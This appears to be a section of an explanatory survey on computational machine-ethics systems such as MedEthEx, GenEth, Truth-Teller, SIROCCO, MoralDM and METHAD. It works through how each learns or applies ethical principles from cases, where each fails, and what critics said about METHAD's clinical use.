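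The principle requires accepting a fully autonomous refusal, whatever the harm. Accepting it has an autonomy differential of 3, which satisfies the first line, while trying again has a differential of −3, which is too low for every line. Within this dilemma, the program therefore turned a prima facie duty into an absolute one. It learned this from the antibiotic case, where the patient will probably die.

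Anderson and colleagues stress that four training cases were enough to learn a principle that covers the other 14. But most of those 14 were easy. If a worker should accept an autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should obviously accept one that will do less damage. This reasoning settles eight of the cases, and similar reasoning settles four more. Only the remaining two required real extrapolation. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous and going without the treatment would cause harm, but the treatment would not improve the patient's quality of life.

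Anderson and colleagues say that the principle supports Ross's view that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good, since a slight harm justifies a second attempt and a slight loss of benefit does not. But the only training case with a slight harm, the chemotherapy case, also has a slight loss of benefit, so a rule that required both for a second attempt would fit the training cases equally well. The program left beneficence out of that condition because it constrains as few duties as possible. The resulting answers agree with the ethicists' in both extrapolated cases, so the principle is plausible, but the support for Ross comes from the ethicists rather than from what the program learned in training.

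### Why not give each duty a fixed weight?

A simpler program would multiply each differential by a fixed weight and add the results, much as JEREMY does with pleasure. Anderson and colleagues rejected this because fixed weights cannot express the relationships between the duties, a limitation that their training cases are enough to prove.

Let n, b and a be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The weighted total must be positive for the right action, so the antibiotic case requires 3a > 4n + 4b. The chemotherapy case requires 2n + 2b > 2a, or n + b > a. Multiplying this by four gives 4n + 4b > 4a, so 3a > 4a, which is impossible if a is positive. A negative a would mean that respecting a patient's wishes counted against an action, and the other two cases also rule it out. The virus case requires a > b and the facial-growth case requires 2b > a, which together require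 a and b to be positive.

The proof is correct, but it depends on the scale that Anderson and colleagues chose. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 for autonomy instead of +2, weights of 4 for non-maleficence, 2 for beneficence and 3 for autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases. In the antibiotic case, for example, the total for accepting would be (−4 × 4) + (−4 × 2) + (9 × 3) = 3. A programmer would have to find the number 8 somehow, and its only purpose would be to make full autonomy outweigh everything else, which ILP achieves with a separate line in the rule. Still, anyone who says that ethics cannot be a weighted sum has to explain why the duties must have those particular scales.

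Philosophers have a more general version of this dispute. In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling considers the view that people ought to do something exactly when the weighted sum of reasons for it exceeds the sum against it. He argues that this view can accommodate cases where either of two factors is enough, or cases where both are necessary, but not both kinds. The MedEthEx principle has both patterns, since a second attempt requires a refusal that is less than fully autonomous and either a harm or a large loss of benefit. In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) defends weighing reasons on a scale and offers an account of how their weights depend on context. If he is right, the MedEthEx cases count against fixed weights but not against weighing.

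Anderson and Anderson (2014) point out in *GenEth* that ILP can also work with very few examples, which suits a subject where agreed cases are scarce, and that people can read the result. They considered support vector machines, a statistical method that can also handle non-linear relationships, but its models have almost no explanatory power. They also compared ILP with decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. On their driving cases, the decision tree's rule was harder to understand than ILP's and covered fewer new cases.

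*ApplE* (2025), a paper on representing ethical decisions in a structured vocabulary, argues that machine learning alone is not enough for ethics, partly because it needs a lot of data and partly because ethical reasoning includes justifying an action. It recommends combining learning with explicit knowledge. Much of this objection does not apply to the Andersons' programs, which need only a handful of cases and store what they learn as explicit principles.

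### How GenEth represents a dilemma

In MedEthEx, the researchers fixed the duties and their scales before training began. GenEth, short for "general ethical dilemma analyzer", drops that assumption. It starts with no duties at all and builds up a list of them in a dialogue with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson define five terms:

- Feature: something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm, with a whole number for how far it is present (positive) or absent (negative).
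- Duty: an obligation to maximize or minimize a feature, with a whole number for how far an action satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) it.
- Action: a list of numbers, one for each duty.
- Case: a list of duty differentials between two actions, with the preferable action's numbers first in the subtraction.
- Principle: a set of clauses joined by "or". Each clause sets a minimum for one or more differentials, and an action is preferable to another if the differentials meet every minimum in at least one clause.

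The main example is a car that can take control from its driver. The driver may be speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something, and the program has to decide whether the car should take over.

In the ethicist's first case, the driver moves into a clear lane with an object ahead, and the car should leave the driver in control. The car avoids the collision (+1) and leaves its lane (−1) whether or not it takes over, so both differentials are zero. Respect for the driver's autonomy is +1 if the driver keeps control and −1 if the car takes over, so the differentials for lane keeping and autonomy are (0, 2).

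In the next case, the driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. Taking control scores +1 for lane keeping and −1 for autonomy, and leaving the driver alone scores the opposite, so the differentials are (2, −2).

### How it learns from the two cases

GenEth starts with a rule so general that it covers everything, then raises the minimums until the rule no longer covers any negative example. For the two driving cases, the process goes as follows:

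1. The lane-change case gives a positive example, (0, 2), and a negative one with the signs reversed, (0, −2). The starting rule requires both differentials to be at least −2, which both examples meet.
2. The program raises the minimum for autonomy to −1. This excludes the negative example, so it stops. The rule is now "autonomy at least −1".
3. The weaving case adds a positive example, (2, −2), and a negative one, (−2, 2). The current rule gets both of them wrong.
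4. The program begins again with the most general rule and raises the minimums until it has excluded both negative examples. It reaches "lane at least −1 and autonomy at least −1", which also excludes the positive weaving example.
5. To cover that example, it adds another clause and raises its minimum for lane keeping. A minimum of 0 would still let in the reversed lane-change case, so it goes up to 1.

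The learned rule is "lane at least −1 and autonomy at least −1, or lane at least 1". A check by hand shows that it covers both cases but neither reversal.

| Preference | (Lane, autonomy) | Lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 | Lane ≥ 1 | Rule covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change: leave the driver in control | (0, 2) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lane change, reversed | (0, −2) | No | No | No |
| Weaving: take control | (2, −2) | No | Yes | Yes |
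| Weaving, reversed | (−2, 2) | No | No | No |

In plain terms, the car should take over if that would keep it in its lane, and otherwise leave the driver alone.

The ethicist then adds a case in which a driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger. This introduces two more duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The car should leave this driver in control. The existing rule already produces that result, so the rule does not change.

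In the next case, a driver who is alone begins to brake for a bale of hay while another vehicle is following so closely that it will hit the car. The car should take over, but neither existing clause allows it to, because taking over reduces the driver's autonomy without improving lane keeping. GenEth adds the clause "collision prevention at least 1". It also adds a minimum of −3 for harm prevention to the clause that protects the driver's autonomy, which would otherwise support leaving this driver in control.

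### Testing the principle on a new case

Two more cases complete the published example. In one, the driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason. In the other, there is a person in front of the car, and the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake. The car should take over in both. From all six cases, GenEth learned that one action is preferable to another if:

- its differential for lane keeping is at least 1, or
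- its differential for collision prevention is at least 1, or
- its differential for harm prevention is at least 1, or
- its differential for the speed limit is at least 1 and for harm prevention at least −1, or
- its differentials for lane keeping, autonomy, the speed limit and harm prevention are all at least −1.

This principle is complete and consistent for the six cases. It covers each of them and none of their reversals.

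A small change to the last case creates a problem. Suppose the car can save the person only by taking over and swerving into the next lane, which is clear. Using the same scoring as the original case, swerving scores −1 for lane keeping, −1 for autonomy and +1 for harm prevention. Staying in the lane scores +1, +1 and −1. The speed limit makes no difference, and neither does collision prevention, which in this example concerns damage to vehicles.

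| Comparison | Lane | Autonomy | Harm prevention | Clause that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerving over staying | −2 | −2 | +2 | Harm prevention at least 1 |
| Staying over swerving | +2 | +2 | −2 | Lane keeping at least 1 |

Swerving and staying are each preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson would presumably call this a tie, since they take GenEth's starting rule, under which every action is preferable to every other, to mean that all actions are equally good. A tie is no better here, because it would make running someone over as good as leaving the lane.

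The mistake arises because lane keeping never conflicts with harm prevention in the six training cases, so the program could fit them all without making one clause depend on the other. The same thing happens whenever any two of lane keeping, collision prevention and harm prevention favour different actions, because each has its own clause that ignores the rest. Completeness and consistency guarantee the right answers only for the training cases. This is true of ILP in general, and *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) still defines both properties relative to the supplied examples and any background knowledge.

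MedEthEx has the same weakness just outside its 18 cases, all of which assume that the treatment does no harm. Suppose a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, and the treatment would greatly improve his life but its side effects would probably cause some harm. Trying again to change his mind has differentials of −2 for non-maleficence, +4 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy, so the principle favours it because of the large benefit. Accepting the refusal has the opposite differentials, and the principle favours it too, because it prevents harm. Many real treatments have side effects, so this significantly restricts what the program can advise about.

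Anderson and Anderson also want a principle to sort a list of possible actions. This requires preferences to be transitive. If one action is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first must be at least as good as the third. The driving principle fails here too. For example, suppose three actions differ only in their autonomy scores, which are −1, 0 and +1. The principle rates the action scoring −1 as preferable to the one scoring 0, and the one scoring 0 as preferable to the one scoring +1, because its last clause allows a differential as low as −1. But it does not rate the action scoring −1 as preferable to the one scoring +1. A sorting program could therefore order the three actions differently depending on which pairs it compared.

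### Provisional verdicts

Anderson and Anderson accept that their driving principle does not cover every situation a driver might face. They call a principle's verdicts on untested cases provisional and expect more cases to refine it. *GENETH*, an earlier version of the paper, shows why with a single duty. From one case with a differential of 2 and its reversal, the program learns to require a differential of at least −1. This correctly covers an untested differential of 1, but it also covers 0, where neither action is better, so the program needs another example to raise the minimum to 1.

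More cases do help with the swerving problem. If an ethicist adds that case with swerving as the right answer, the program can repair the lane clause by also requiring a harm-prevention differential of at least −1. Staying in the lane then no longer counts as preferable when it means hitting someone. But the principle would still produce a tie if the car could swerve to avoid an empty parked vehicle, because the new condition concerns only harm to people. The ethicist would have to add that case too.

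It is hard to know when to stop adding cases. On the scales used in the six driving cases, the five duties allow 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 combinations of differentials, although many would never occur on a road. GenEth helps somewhat by prompting the ethicist for cases with combinations of duties that the principle does not yet contain. A programmer could also have a computer search all the combinations for any in which the rule holds in both directions. Anderson and colleagues chose logical rules partly because they allow automatic consistency checks. Such a search would find the swerving case, but an ethicist would still have to decide it.

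Newer forms of ILP might need fewer corrections. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the FOLD family of algorithms, which learn default rules with exceptions from small sets of data. A default rule for the car might be to stay in its lane unless leaving it would save someone. This form is closer to how people state traffic rules, but the algorithm could learn the exception only from a case in which leaving the lane would save someone.

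### Who chooses the duties and the numbers?

The ethicist supplies GenEth's features and their numbers, and the program helps mainly by finding contradictions. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite answers, one of the answers is wrong or the description of the cases leaves something out. GenEth then prompts the ethicist to change an answer, add a feature or widen a scale.

Anderson and Anderson use the example of a machine that reminds patients to take medication and can notify an overseer, such as a nurse, if they refuse. In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the drug, so the machine should notify the overseer. From this, the program GenEth infers a duty to minimize harm. In the second case, the drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable, so the machine should not notify. GenEth infers a duty to minimize benefit, but the ethicist rejects this,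 and the program changes it to a duty to maximize benefit. No duty now favours the right answer, so GenEth prompts the ethicist for a missing duty, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

Then the ethicist enters a case in which the drug has a large benefit and the machine should notify the overseer. The numbers are the same as in the case with the small benefit, so the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist widens the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2. Finally, the ethicist enters a case in which a patient with little to gain from the drug does not respond to the reminder. The machine should notify the overseer, but the numbers match those for the patient who said no, so the ethicist adds a duty to maximize interaction. The resulting principle supports notifying the overseer if the patient would otherwise suffer harm or lose a large benefit, or if the patient does not respond.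 Using GenEth in this way, the Andersons also recovered a principle equivalent to the one from MedEthEx, without fixing its three duties in advance.

This procedure is useful because it forces people to explain why they treat similar cases differently, but it does not check whether the explanation is good. If an ethicist gave opposite answers for a rich resident and a poor one, GenEth would report a contradiction, which the ethicist could remove by entering wealth as a feature. The program requires only that the preferred action do better on at least one duty. The prejudice would at least appear in the principle, where other people could see it and object.

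The numbers are also less exact than they look. In the published driving cases, the difference between running over a pedestrian and sparing him is 2 points of harm prevention, while the difference for the driver in danger from the vehicle behind is 4. Few people would defend that ratio, but it doesn't affect the result here because both cases easily meet the harm clause's required differential of 1. This tolerance of rough numbers is an advantage over a weighted sum, in which every point changes the total. Still, the answer in a case near a minimum can change if somebody rates a harm as slight instead of severe, or a refusal as fully autonomous instead of partly so.

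GenEth has no features for how likely an outcome is or when it will happen. Anderson and Anderson leave other parts of the machine to account for both when supplying the numbers. The machine therefore judges that a patient will "probably" come to harm before it applies the principle, and the principle cannot correct that judgement.

### What happens when ethicists disagree?

The method depends on agreement about the right answers. For MedEthEx, Anderson and colleagues took those answers from only two sources, a book on medical decision-making by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and their own project's ethicist. They describe the ethicist's views as reflecting a general consensus. When they later compared GenEth's answers with those of five ethicists, the dilemma about refusing treatment caused the most disagreement.

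Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They expect this to rule out fewer decisions than one might fear, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other.

They say GenEth can show what the remaining disputes are about. Two ethicists might differ over whether a feature is relevant, how strongly it is present or which duty should take priority. Suppose they disagree about whether to notify a nurse when a resident ignores a reminder. If only one has entered a duty to maximize interaction, they can argue about whether silence matters. If they have entered the same duties and numbers and still disagree, the dispute is about priority, and more information about the resident will not settle it.

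GenEth stores one answer for each case, so its principle does not record whether the ethicists were unanimous or nearly evenly split. Anderson and Anderson suggest that a future version could attach a degree of certainty to each clause, perhaps based on the size of the majority that agreed on its training cases. A care robot could then call a nurse when the only clause supporting an action came from cases decided by a narrow majority.

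## How do systems use past cases to judge a new one?

The Andersons' programs learn a rule from cases and then judge new cases by the rule alone. Other programs keep the cases and compare each new dilemma with them. This method, called case-based reasoning, is a computer version of casuistry and resembles the way lawyers argue from precedent.

These designers start from precedents because abstract principles often do not make clear which situations they cover. The code of the American National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put public safety first and to keep clients' information confidential. An engineer who finds cracks in a client's building cannot tell from the code how dangerous they must be before she has to report them, but she can read what the society's ethics board decided about earlier engineers who found defects.

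*Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* says that logicians' favourite tools don't suit ethics, partly because of this gap between principles and facts. It adds that philosophers have never agreed on the best ethical theory. HERA applies logic to ethical principles, but only after a programmer has decided which facts in the situation count as bad. When a system uses precedents, the people who judged the earlier cases have already made some of those decisions.

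McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, call ethics a "weak analytic domain", meaning that people must justify decisions with arguments but cannot prove them correct. They drew on the ethicist Carson Strong's procedure for medical dilemmas. An ethicist using it lists the relevant principles, the possible actions and the morally important ways in which cases of this type differ. The ethicist then finds a paradigm for each action, which is a real or imaginary case in which that action would be justified, and asks which paradigm the new case most resembles.

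In the example of the refused pill, the paradigm case for accepting the refusal might be a clear-headed resident turning down a vitamin. The paradigm case for calling the nurse might be a confused resident turning down a heart drug. A confused resident refusing a vitamin resembles both cases, so somebody has to judge which resemblance matters more.

### Truth-Teller

Truth-Teller carries out the comparison step of Strong's procedure. It takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a short text on how they are alike and different.

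A person first encodes each dilemma by recording who must decide, who would hear the truth and who else would be affected. The record also includes their relationships, chosen from about 80 types, and the possible actions, with the reasons for each. The reasons form a hierarchy with four general ones at the top: fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

In McLaren and Ashley's main example, Victor is a young lawyer whose client needs a complex transaction that he has never handled, and he must decide whether to admit his inexperience. Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months too old. He must decide whether to ignore it. Truth-Teller compares the two dilemmas in four phases:

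1. Alignment: the program pairs similar reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and Terry has a reason to enforce the rules of the game. Both reasons come under fairness, so the program matches them. Terry's wish to set an example of honesty for children has no counterpart, and the program marks it as a difference.
2. Qualification: the program labels what makes each reason stronger or weaker. Fairness is stronger in Victor's case because a client trusts a lawyer more than opposing players trust a coach. Terry's reasons for telling the truth are all principled and unselfish, while one of Victor's is the hope of future business.
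3. Marshaling: the program chooses which similarities and differences to present. Victor and Terry share reasons both for and against telling the truth, so it puts the similarities first and then argues about the differences.
4. Interpretation: the program turns the selected points into English.

The finished text gives reasons why Victor has the stronger basis for telling the truth, then reasons why Terry does. It doesn't recommend an action for either man.

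The program treats one reason as stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it does better on trust, duty, altruism or principle and worse on none of them. The second condition works like HERA's Pareto-inspired principle, since a gain in trust cannot make up for a loss in altruism. It avoids choosing weights, but it leaves many pairs of reasons unranked.

As McLaren and Ashley word the test, two reasons can also each count as stronger than the other. This happens when one has more critical consequences, the other involves more trust, and they are otherwise equal. Truth-Teller probably avoids most of these contradictions because it treats a large difference in consequences as a separate kind of comparison. For example, in Josh's case, a murderer has asked him for the next victim's address. When Truth-Teller compares this case with Victor's, it reports that a life is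 at stake only in Josh's case and that the dilemmas are difficult to compare. It then lists Josh's reasons for withholding the address and Victor's less critical reasons, but gives no argument about who has the stronger case for honesty.

#### What five ethicists thought of it

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade 22 comparisons as if undergraduates had written them. The program Truth-Teller had written 20 of them, about randomly chosen pairs of cases. A graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written one each. The ethicists knew that a program had written some of the comparisons, but not which ones. They gave each comparison three separate marks, each out of ten.

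| | Truth-Teller, 20 texts | People, 2 texts | Truth-Teller, 5 texts about Victor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness | 6.3 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Completeness | 6.2 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Sensitivity to context | 6.1 | 7.8 | 7.0 |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the ethicists graded, as a set, five comparisons of Victor's case with other cases. McLaren and Ashley think the marks rose partly because the ethicists could see more easily how the program adapted to each new case.

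Two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker human text on all three marks. The comparison is rough, as McLaren and Ashley acknowledge, because there were only two human texts and they covered different pairs of cases from the program's. One of the five ethicists was Strong, who may have been more sympathetic than most to a program built for his method.

In their comments, several ethicists complained that the program didn't explore "what if" questions. A human adviser might ask whether Victor could bring in an experienced colleague, but Truth-Teller treats the facts as fixed. The ethicists also questioned some of the matches between reasons. One doubted that improving one's professional status and making money should both count simply as "producing benefit". Two reasons can always match if the category is broad enough, so the program's judgements depend heavily on the hierarchy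 its designers wrote.

### SIROCCO

Someone has to choose the two cases for Truth-Teller, but an engineer with a new problem usually does not know which precedent to read. SIROCCO, the System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes, is designed to find one. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) presents it as a tool that finds past cases and ethics codes for engineers and students analysing a new case.

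Its precedents are the published opinions of the engineering society's ethics board. In one, tenants sue the owner of an apartment building over its defects, and the owner's lawyer hires an engineer to inspect it. The engineer finds structural faults that put the tenants in immediate danger. The lawyer tells him to keep this confidential because of the lawsuit, and he does. The board decided he had acted unethically, because his duty to public safety outweighed his duty of confidentiality.

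An opinion like this "operationalizes" a code by tying it to particular facts. The code requires engineers to protect the public, and the opinion establishes that an immediate structural danger to tenants is enough to override a lawyer's instruction. SIROCCO stores these links between codes and facts with the case.

To encode a case, a person rewrites it as a timeline in a restricted language. Each step names who did what to whom and when, using a fixed vocabulary of actions and events. The limited vocabulary makes cases comparable, but two people may still describe the same case differently, and the program could then retrieve different precedents. McLaren and Ashley built a web tool to keep the descriptions consistent and tested how much small changes in a description affected the first phase of retrieval.

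SIROCCO first searches quickly for stored cases that contain the same kinds of events as the new one, then checks more carefully whether the events in the best candidates fit together in the same way. For example, two cases may both contain a hidden defect and a report to the authorities, but the engineer may have hidden the defect in one and reported it in the other. The quick search will match these cases, but the closer check should separate them. SIROCCO then suggests codes and earlier opinions that the board cited in the matching cases, choosing those whose supporting facts also appear in the new case.

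SIROCCO stops there and gives no verdict. McLaren thought a program that proposed decisions would oversimplify people's obligations and assume that one form of ethical reasoning was best. Giving only a verdict would also have a practical drawback, because the two sides of a dispute often cite different codes, and an engineer who sees only the program's conclusion could miss the consideration that ought to change her mind.

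McLaren later compared the program's suggestions with the codes and precedents the board had cited for the same cases. SIROCCO's suggestions matched the board's citations more closely than those of a full-text search program or a version of SIROCCO without the stored links between codes and facts. This is good evidence that the links help the program find relevant material. It is weaker evidence about whether any single suggestion is relevant, because the board may leave out a relevant code it considered too obvious to mention.

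### MoralDM

Dehghani and colleagues built MoralDM in 2008 to model how people make moral decisions. Unlike Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, it chooses an action. It combines analogy with rules about utility and about protected values, which people refuse to trade for other benefits.

One of its test dilemmas comes from psychological research on such values. A convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people but cause 100 deaths in the first camp. JEREMY would divert the convoy. Many people refuse because they will not cause deaths, even to prevent more.

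MoralDM represents this refusal by comparing utilities by order of magnitude. If no protected value is involved, it chooses the action with the clearly better outcome. If one is involved, the program becomes less sensitive to numbers and treats 1,000 lives and 100 lives as close. It then favors inaction, so it leaves the convoy alone.

At the same time, another part of the program compares the dilemma with ones it has already solved. It looks for matching relationships, so a dilemma about a convoy can match one about a runaway tram if both involve moving a danger from one group to another. It then applies the earlier choice to the new case. If only one part reaches an answer, MoralDM uses it. If the two disagree, MoralDM follows the rules, so past cases decide the outcome only when the rules give no answer.

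The program itself converts simplified English into logic, so the researchers have less room to adjust a description until it gives the answer they want. Dehghani and colleagues reported that the program reproduced people's typical choices in the psychologists' dilemmas and that its analogies improved as it stored more solved cases.

These results support MoralDM as a model of human psychology, but they do not show that its choices are right. If anyone uses MoralDM as an adviser, LaCroix's objection to treating survey majorities as correct answers applies. A preference for doing nothing could be a sound moral rule or a bias that the program has copied.

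### METHAD

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a prototype intended to advise on many kinds of medical dilemma, not only the refusals that MedEthEx handles. Training converts past cases into a set of weights, which METHAD applies to each new patient without consulting the cases again. Unlike SIROCCO, it therefore cannot cite a precedent.

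METHAD assesses only whether medical staff should carry out or continue a particular treatment. Its output ranges from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour) and is based on three of the four principles of principlism. Meier and colleagues left out the fourth, justice.

#### What the user enters

The user enters 20 facts about the case, including how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely that is, and how large and likely the possible harms are. A slider records whether the patient cares more about a longer life or a better one, since a treatment such as dialysis can improve one while worsening the other.

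For autonomy, the user rates the patient's capacity to decide as full, moderate, marginal or absent. Clinicians normally make a yes-or-no judgement, and Meier and colleagues describe the two middle options as experimental. If capacity is impaired, METHAD also takes into account how well any written instructions the patient left fit the present decision, and how well a relative or other representative knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows what the patient wanted, METHAD is meant to rely on benefits and harms alone.

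#### How the network calculates

The program's core is a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network in which every node stands for a concept people can name. METHAD's map has 21 nodes, such as "autonomy" and "beneficence", and 54 connections. Each connection has a weight, positive if the first node raises the second and negative if it lowers it.

At each step, a node multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. An S-shaped function then converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The node passes this new value to other nodes, and the process repeats until the values settle.

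This example of one update uses invented weights and only two of the autonomy node's inputs. Decision-making capacity has a weight of 0.9, and being an adult has a weight of 0.4. Full capacity counts as 1, moderate as ⅔, marginal as ⅓ and none as 0. The patient is an adult, which counts as 1. A common S-shaped function is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the total.

| Capacity | Weighted total | New value of the autonomy node |
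|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3 | 0.79 |
| Moderate | 0.9 × ⅔ + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Marginal | 0.9 × ⅓ + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.67 |
| None | 0.9 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.60 |

If the connection from autonomy to "follow the patient's preference" had a hypothetical weight of 0.8, a fully capable patient would add 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.63 to that node's next total, and a patient with no capacity would add 0.48. These weights would be poor, because full capacity should make a much larger difference, and training has to find weights that produce that difference.

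#### How it learned the weights

Ethicists on the team decided which nodes to include and which to connect. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, then set the strengths, or weights, of the connections. It starts with random sets of weights and checks which produce results closest to the known answers. It combines the best sets into new ones, makes occasional random changes, and repeats the process until the results are good enough or stop improving.

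The answers came from 69 cases in published collections on medical ethics. Meier and colleagues rejected court rulings as a source because what is legal is not always ethical. They also rejected public surveys because survey questions cannot include enough clinical detail. Where a book gave no answer, the team's ethicists chose the one they thought an ethics committee would most likely give. The team also made copies of cases with a single fact changed so the algorithm could learn which facts mattered.

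Meier and colleagues preferred this method to the Andersons' logical rules because clinical cases are rarely clear-cut and a rule covering every factor would become long and convoluted. They also preferred it to a large neural network because it needs fewer examples and people can inspect the result. A doctor can see which node stands for autonomy and how strongly it affects the others, but 54 interacting weights are harder to follow than the four lines MedEthEx learned.

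The disadvantage appeared when competent patients, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions, refused treatment that would greatly benefit them. METHAD's support for treating them against their will was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the correct answers. In most of its training cases, a large benefit with few side effects was a good reason to treat, and METHAD had not learned that a competent refusal overrides this. The team corrected the error by adding more cases in which autonomy was decisive. A network of weights can only approximate the absolute priority that MedEthEx's rule gives to competent refusals.

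#### Results on unseen cases

The team trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third, using three different splits and training ten models for each. They counted an output of 0.5 or more as approval of the treatment. On the training cases, METHAD's number differed from the ethicists' by 0.11 on average, and its verdict matched theirs 92% of the time. On unseen cases, the average difference was 0.23, and the verdicts matched 75% of the time.

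| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

The drop is unsurprising because the training set had only 46 cases, two thirds of the 69, which was fewer than the number of weights to set. Meier and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that METHAD would need hundreds more cases.

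An agreement rate of 75% is also hard to judge without a baseline. If ethicists had approved treatment in 60% of the cases, a program that always approved would score 60%, and METHAD would be only modestly better. Meier and colleagues do not report how often the ethicists approved treatment. The high score for refusals is probably partly due to the extra training cases on autonomy. The score for mental health is based on only three cases, so it means very little.

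The agreement rate also doesn't show how large the errors are. An output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the ethicists' answer is 0.6, while an output of 0.55 counts as right if their answer is 1, even though its error is larger.

### What critics said about METHAD

Meier, Hein and colleagues list more than twenty published responses on *METHAD*, the project's web page. Probably the most serious objection comes from Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), who argue in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* that a program trained on ethics committees' verdicts can at best imitate the committees. They contrast this with programs that detect lung cancer, which can outperform radiologists because their training includes early scans in which doctors missed a cancer that later became obvious. But no later test reveals that an ethics committee was wrong.

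They also point out that METHAD trained mostly on easy cases. It is fairly clear that doctors should operate on an unconscious adult if the operation will probably save his life, but much less clear whether a child should endure three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. A trade-off that is right in the first case may be wrong in the second, so a program cannot simply extend the pattern from easy cases to hard ones. MedEthEx avoided part of this problem because its cases differed only along three fixed scales. METHAD covers more of medicine, so there is less reason to assume that its cases form one pattern.

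Meier and colleagues aimed only to reproduce what committees typically recommend, and Demaree-Cotton and colleagues agree that this could help when there is no time to call a committee. To improve on it, they suggest combining verdicts from many committees, which would even out individual committees' mistakes. They also suggest training on very large numbers of ordinary people's judgements about short, simple cases, which could reveal how people weigh intentions, harms and fairness.

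They are more optimistic about transparency. A committee that disagrees with METHAD can see how much weight it gave to autonomy and explain why autonomy should get more or less weight in this patient's case. The program could therefore improve the committee's discussion even when its recommendation is wrong.

Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of the inputs are subjective, so two nurses could enter different numbers for the same patient and get different advice. Meier and colleagues accept that some inputs are open to interpretation, and they designed the form so that patients could help fill it in. This is a sensible way to record a patient's preferences, but people can still disagree about other inputs, such as how likely a side effect is.

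Coin and Dubljević also think that METHAD is biased towards treatment because it has no neutral result, and 0.5 counts as approval. The threshold alone can't cause much bias, since few outputs will be exactly 0.5. The errors about competent refusals are better evidence for their concern. They also suspect that the bias arises because the program counts consequences twice, as benefits and as harms, and gives too little room to duties and fairness. Their own model gives the agent, the action and the consequences separate scores from −2 to +2, with 0 for missing information. That would help a nurse, because a 0.5 from METHAD could mean either that strong reasons balance each other or that little is known about the patient.

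Critics also objected to the omission of justice. Meier and colleagues left it out because countries and philosophers disagree about how to distribute medical resources fairly, and any choice would have built one health system's politics into the program. The user therefore has to decide questions such as whether a treatment is too expensive. In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) reply that an algorithm that ignores justice is unethical, because unequal access to care affects the other decisions. If a patient's outlook is poor because she could not afford earlier treatment, METHAD records the outlook but not the cause.

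A program that applied one theory of justice everywhere would be wrong for many hospitals, but so would one that judged each patient's case without considering other patients' needs. Users can add and change nodes in Meier and colleagues' map, so a hospital could add its own rule for allocating scarce beds. The hospital would then need training cases in which scarcity affected the decision.

Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou questioned METHAD's purpose, calling it an example of "technical sweetness" because its makers found it interesting to build but did not first explain why it was needed for ethical decisions. Meier and colleagues had suggested using it to train students, to give informal guidance in cases too minor for a committee and, one day, to make decisions in emergencies with too many patients for people to consider individually. Rahimzadeh and colleagues rejected the last use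 and wanted people to keep control. The disagreement is small in the near term, since Meier and colleagues do not intend METHAD to work unsupervised in the foreseeable future.

The published reply by METHAD's developers, which PhilArchive lists as *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022), separates criticism of how they developed the system from the question of whether hospitals should use such systems at all. More training cases could address some of the criticism of METHAD's development, but not the objection that patients are owed a human decision.

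### Language models as clinical ethics advisers

A language model removes one of METHAD's main limitations, because the user can describe a case in ordinary words and include facts that don't fit a form. It can also discuss justice, suggest alternatives and ask the "what if" questions that the ethicists found lacking in Truth-Teller. But it has no labelled autonomy node to inspect, and the reasons it writes may not be the ones that produced its answer.

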